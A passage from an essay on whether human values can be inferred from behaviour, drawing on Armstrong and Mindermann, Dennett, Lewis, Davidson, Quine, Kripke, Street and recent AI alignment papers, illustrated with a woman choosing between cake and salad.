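The critic also doubted that a person's models would work outside the person. These models depend on her senses, habits and surroundings, and they contain her errors. A machine that copied her mistaken ideas about engineering would be no better an engineer than she is, and one that searched through far more options than she considers would often reach cases where her labels give bad answers. Armstrong replied that the machine should begin with clear cases. Most people think they should help someone who is drowning if they easily can. A machine that understood what "drowning" and "help" refer to could carry out this preference with equipment that nobody had imagined.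 In unclear cases, it would give the preference less weight and rely more on meta-preferences.

They also disagreed about what to keep. The critic would reject any machine that acted on people's present models of each other's values, since those models may rest on bad information or muddled philosophy. Armstrong shared the fear that this could prevent moral improvement, but was reluctant to discard any proto-preference completely, even one that a person's meta-preferences would overrule. He preferred to give such a preference a very low weight, because he did not know where discarding preferences would end. At the end of the exchange, the critic still thought that proto-preferences could not be identified without further assumptions, but expressed more optimism about this approach to learning values than about any other.

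### What brain measurements add

The critic predicted that most neuroscientists and cognitive scientists would say they could not find people's models and labels, then or within ten years. Armstrong admitted that he had been "a bit glib" about neuroscience and that this use of it was still close to science fiction.

Neuroscientists can measure something simpler with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of large groups of brain cells. Researchers have repeatedly found that activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, tends to rise with how much a person will pay for something or how highly she rates it. According to De Font-Reaulx, neuroscience overwhelmingly supports the view that the brain calculates expected values in a common currency. If he is right, saying that people's values guide their choices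 is more than a convenient way to describe behaviour.

A signal of this kind still falls well short of a proto-preference, because it shows roughly how strongly a person's brain responds to an option but not how she imagines the option or why she wants it. Researchers also identify it as a value signal because it matches what people choose or say. Suppose the woman's signal is stronger for salad when she orders in advance and stronger for cake at the counter. The observer has learned that her valuation changes, which counts against the idea that she merely pointed at the wrong tray. But he does not know whether the sight of cake distorts the signal or the signal is right both times. As with response times, he needs an assumption about how the measurement relates to her values, like the one Bernheim and Rangel made about addiction cues.

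Armstrong's more modest suggestion is to use neuroscience to check what people say. He is fairly sure it could show, for example, that people are truthful when they call anchoring a bias. A reliable test of sincerity would support half of what the friend assumed when the woman said she shouldn't have had the cake, but she could be sincere and still be wrong about what is good for her.

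## Denying that there are hidden values to find

The sceptic assumes that the woman at the café either values salad above cake or does not, and argues that her behaviour cannot reveal which. Armstrong and Mindermann build this assumption into their set-up. If there is no fact about whether she values salad above cake, the observer has not missed anything.

People who deny the fact hold different views. An *eliminativist* thinks nobody has values, beliefs or desires. The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to describe people so much better that we will drop these notions. An *interpretationist* thinks that to have values is to be something others can usefully interpret as having them. A *constructivist* thinks people partly make their values by reflecting and by interpreting themselves and each other, so there may be no answer about salad and cake until someone has done this.

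Eliminativism removes the sceptic's question but creates a serious problem. If the woman has no values, her friend cannot serve them well or badly, so the eliminativist needs another account of what it is to help her. Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* opens with the words "Humans have no values", but he immediately adds that this holds unless one makes strong assumptions about their rationality. On the other two views, she does have values, but having them means something different.

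### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, one works out its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The interpreter starts by assuming perfect rationality and familiar desires, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. He then lowers the standard of rationality as needed, and attributes a bizarre or harmful desire only if he has a special explanation for it.

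Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really does have beliefs and desires. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective matter. He imagines Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics alone. He argues that they would still miss a real pattern if they did not see that a stockbroker could have placed the same order with countless different movements of his fingers and vocal cords.

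Philosophers disagree about whether this makes Dennett a realist. He calls his view a mild realism, while Hattiangadi and Stefánsson count him among those who think interpreters project beliefs and desires onto a purely physical world. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote his 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, but that talk of them is "practically indispensable".

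The intentional stance does give a reason to reject one of the degenerate pairs. Dennett notes that one could describe a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but he rejects it because we already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The claim that the woman always wants to do exactly what she does has the same defect, because an observer must know what she will do before saying what she wants.

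The reversed account, on which she aims at what she dislikes, predicts her lunches as well as the sensible account does. Dennett excludes such readings with his rule that an interpreter should attribute the desires a person *ought* to have. This rule is a normative assumption, much like Lewis's principle of charity. Dennett regards radically different but equally good interpretations of a human being as "practically negligible". That is plausible for interpretations that follow his rule, but their predictive success is not evidence for the rule.

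### A stance taken in order to help

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong adapts Dennett's idea and claims that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation people choose for a purpose, not a fact about the world. Dennett's purpose is prediction, whereas people take Armstrong's *preference stance* to find out what someone prefers and then satisfy those preferences. Armstrong says that a machine could predict and manipulate people perfectly, still conclude that they are fully rational, and not be wrong. Humans instinctively take much the same preference stance towards each other, which he thinks is why preferences feel like part of the world.

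Armstrong's version lacks the independent test that Dennett's has. A predictive stance like Dennett's fails when its predictions turn out false. The matching test for a preference stance is whether the helper satisfies the person's preferences, but on Armstrong's view the person has no preferences apart from the stance to check against.

The post was a reply to a commenter, who then argued that people do have preferences in an objective sense. The commenter preferred a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and held that anyone who denied this was factually wrong. Armstrong denied that an arbitrary outside observer would find any specific preferences in humans. He accepted that people have preferences in a subjective sense, which they define through empathy and self-reflection. The commenter then suggested that an observer who completely understood conscious experience would surely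 see that people like some things more than others.

Agony is the commenter's best example, because how it feels seems to be a reason to count it as bad whatever the sufferer then does. An observer who accepts this can reject some reversed accounts, but appealing to feelings helps much less in the lunch example. The woman enjoys both cake and feeling healthy, and the observer cannot work out from those feelings which should count for more.

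### Lewis and Davidson on rival interpretations

Lewis and Davidson both accept that interpretation might leave something open, but they have different views of what it leaves open. Lewis presupposes that the physical facts (P) about Karl, the person being interpreted, determine his beliefs and desires as far as anything does, so that "where determination by P leaves off, there indeterminacy begins". On his view, there could not be two physically identical women, one of whom secretly valued salad and the other cake.

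In his 1983 postscripts, Lewis says that if several ways of interpreting people are tied for best, a person's attitudes are indeterminate wherever those interpretations conflict. Attitudes can also be indeterminate if it is unclear which kind of creature an interpreter should compare the person with. When we talk about such a person, Lewis says, we can credit them only with the attitudes that all the tied interpretations assign or, more daringly, with every attitude that any of them assigns.

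Suppose that two interpretations of the woman are tied. In one, the cake is a lapse, and in the other, the advance order is an anxious mistake. We could cautiously say that she wants to be healthy and likes cake, but that there is no truth about which lunch she values more. We could also make the more daring claim that she values each lunch above the other. Both are fair descriptions of a divided person, but her friend can't use either to decide what to bring.

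Davidson thought that rival interpretations were common and harmless. The air can be at both 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. He made the same point about values. If 1, 2 and 3 represent how someone values three options, so do −17, −2 and 13. The example below applies both sets of numbers to lunch and adds a reversed account.

| | First numbers | Davidson's alternative | Reversed account |
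|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 1 | −17 | 3 |
| Soup | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Salad | 3 | 13 | 1 |
| How she chooses | Takes the highest | Takes the highest | Takes the lowest |
| Best lunch to bring her | Salad | Salad | Cake |

Each number in the second column is 15 times the first, minus 32. Similarly, a Fahrenheit temperature is 1.8 times the Celsius one, plus 32. Both conversions multiply by a positive number, so they preserve the order of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Anyone who knows which scale is in use will make the same decisions with either. The reversed account, which subtracts each number from 4, fits the same behaviour, but a friend who relied on it would go out for cake.

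A defender of Davidson might point out that thermometers can run backwards too, a comparison the commenter on Armstrong's post made. Anders Celsius's original scale put boiling at 0 and freezing at 100, but it misled nobody who knew how it worked, because they read high numbers as cold. On the reversed account of the woman, high numbers still mean "better for her", and she aims at low ones. If we reinterpreted high numbers to mean "worse for her", we would have the first account in a different notation. The comparison with temperature therefore applies only to changes of notation, not to rival accounts of what is good for her.

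Dennett also thought the comparison flawed, for a different reason. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he imagines that Brown and Jones have each worked out what Ella believes and wants. They mostly agree but sometimes make different predictions. For example, Brown may predict that Ella will decide to kill herself when Jones does not. Each is sometimes right and treats his failures as noise, and the failures may have no pattern that would let either of them improve. Dennett concludes that both may have found a real pattern, and that no deeper fact makes one of them right about Ella's mind. Even her suicide would not necessarily show that Brown had the better interpretation.

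Compatible planner-reward pairs never differ in this way over what the agent will do. A closer parallel is a case in one of Dennett's footnotes, where two people agree exactly on what a machine will do but credit it with different programs, and so disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett says there is no answer to the question of which program it really has. The abstract of *Measuring the Mental*, which weighs the arguments for and against the temperature analogy, similarly traces much of the indeterminacy of meaning to indeterminacy about rationality. If two people agreed on what counts as an error, their interpretations might differ only in scale, but the observer at the café lacks that agreement.

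Davidson did not conclude that there are no facts about what people want. In the introduction to *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), he describes one essay as an attempt to put to rest the doubt that there are such facts. He also denies that accepting indeterminacy means giving up *first-person authority*, the presumption that people are right when they sincerely say what they believe or want. First-person authority would entitle the friend to start from what the woman says, but it does not help him when she sincerely says one thing at breakfast and another at the counter.

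### Translation and rule-following

Davidson took the idea of indeterminacy from his teacher W. V. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. She could translate it as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit parts". If she chooses the second, she can adjust her translations of other expressions, such as "is the same as", so that her translations still fit everything the speakers say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine concluded that no translation is uniquely correct and that we should abandon our traditional understanding of meaning.

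In both problems, an observer can change an assumption about one unknown and compensate by changing an assumption about another. But a hunter would look for the same animal under either translation, whereas the woman's friend would buy a different lunch depending on which values the friend attributed to her. To conclude that there is nothing about meaning for the linguist to get right, Quine also needed a view about what meaning could consist in. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns only what an observer can infer.

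Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains a closer parallel. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. A sceptic suggests she has always used "plus" to mean "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both meanings. Kripke rejects the reply that she meant addition because she would answer 125 if asked for 68 + 57. He objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If she often forgets to carry a digit, we say she adds badly, not that she is correctly calculating a stranger function. But we can call those answers mistakes only if we already know that she means addition.

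The observer at the café has the same difficulty, because he can call the cake a mistake only if he already knows what the woman values. But Kripke's sceptic considers her conscious experience as well as her dispositions, and concludes that no fact about her makes it true that she meant addition.

The solution that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein does not carry over well to values. On this solution, we say that someone means addition when her answers agree with the community's often enough. This works for sums because everyone who adds should get the same answer, but two people can prefer different lunches without either being wrong. A community could perhaps settle what people call a lapse, but it could not show that a particular person values salad by pointing out that most people do.

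### The friend still has to choose

Suppose there is no fact about which lunch the woman values more, and her friend at the shop can afford only one. Whichever he buys, some interpretation that fits her behaviour perfectly implies that he bought the wrong one. Calling the interpretations equally good does not help him, because he still has to act on one of them. He therefore faces the sceptic's question again as a question about what to do, and he can no longer hope that further evidence will answer it.

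A constructivist can reply that this is an ethical question, and that people can give reasons for and against the possible answers. Sharon Street defends such a view in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008). On her account, something is a reason for a person if the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons. The friend can therefore ask which reading of the lunch the woman could defend by her own standards. If she thinks people should keep the plans they make when calm, that favours salad. If she has decided that she worries too much about food, that favours cake. The reversed account is hard to defend this way, because the friend knows of no standard of hers by which she would be better off with what she avoids.

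Asking her may change the answer as well as reveal it. Dennett observes that language often forces people to express desires more exact than the ones they had. Someone who asks for a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy might have been happy with several other wines, but asking for that one gives them an interest in getting it. In the same way, the woman may have had no settled view about tomorrow's lunch until her friend asked. If she thinks about it and says "salad", she may be making up her mind rather than reporting a preference she already had.

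If interpretation helps to make her values, a café owner could manipulate them by repeatedly telling her, until she agrees, that she is the kind of person who treats herself. The constructivist can object that she would reject this influence if she saw how it worked. He has to judge the influence by her current standards, because it would be acceptable by the ones the owner wants to give her.

A harder objection is that the friend knows the woman's standards only by interpreting her. When she says that she cares about health, he has to decide whether she is sincere and how much weight she gives it, and the sceptic can offer rival readings of that too. The constructivist has to stop interpreting at some point, and he stops at standards that the friend and the woman already share. Davidson likewise thought that we ultimately have nothing to appeal to beyond our own standards of rationality.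 Shared standards are enough for two people who can argue with each other about lunch, but they don't help Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who begins with no standards.

### Values without a common measure

Perhaps the friend cannot find out which lunch the woman values more because she values them in ways that have no common scale. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that the notion of a preference leaves out most of what people care about. Saying that someone prefers one thing to another may mean that she is disposed to choose it, likes it more, or judges it better overall. The woman might be disposed to choose cake and like it more, but judge salad better. None of these facts explains why she favours an option, so a helper cannot use them to work out how her preferences would extend to options she has never considered.

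Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options under separate concepts, such as health or beauty. She then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and how she does so may depend on the context. Finally, she decides. In the following example, with invented scores, the woman gives health 70 per cent of the weight when she orders in advance and 30 per cent at the counter.

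| | Health | Pleasure | Total in advance | Total at the counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Cake | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Fruit tart | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

Her evaluations of salad and cake never change, and her choices conflict only because the weights change. A friend who knows this can see that a fruit tart, which the café has never sold, would be better for her than cake on either weighting. He can rule out the cake without deciding which weighting is mistaken, but he still has to decide between the tart and the salad.

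Sometimes a person may be unable to weigh her values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. The usual test for such a gap in her preferences is to improve one option slightly. If she were exactly indifferent, she would choose the improved option, but if she has a gap, she may still be undecided. Someone who failed to notice the improvement would also remain undecided, so an observer has to know something about her planner to interpret the result.

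Separate evaluations do not remove the sceptical problem either, since one could reverse the sign of every score along with the planner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by assuming *resource rationality*, which means that people use their limited time and thinking power well. An observer who assumes this can explain a habit as a way to save effort, and gives more weight to choices made after longer thought. The assumption rules out that the woman aims at what is worst for her, because she would then be using her limited powers badly. It still treats people as mostly competent, though it makes more allowance for their limits. It could mislead the friend if the woman thinks longer about her advance orders only because they make her anxious.

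Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, takes the argument about incommensurable values further. He draws on Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so there are no correct weights to discover. Spizzirri accepts that a helper can represent such values separately, but argues that this only postpones the difficulty, because the helper must still choose one option when he acts and has only three ways to do so. Spizzirri thinks that applying a weighting brings back the common measure, choosing arbitrarily gives up the claim to be acting on the person's values, and asking the person every time is impractical on a large scale. He concludes that any account of someone's values has to stay open to revision.

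Spizzirri's argument depends on Berlin being right. He states this as a condition in one place and treats it as established in another. He also objects too strongly to arbitrary choice. If neither lunch is worse by the woman's values, a friend who chooses for her by tossing a coin does not act against those values. The friend would go wrong only if he thought she was undecided when she was not, and he can often find out by asking her. A machine that makes millions of choices for people cannot ask about each one, so Spizzirri's worry has more force in that case.
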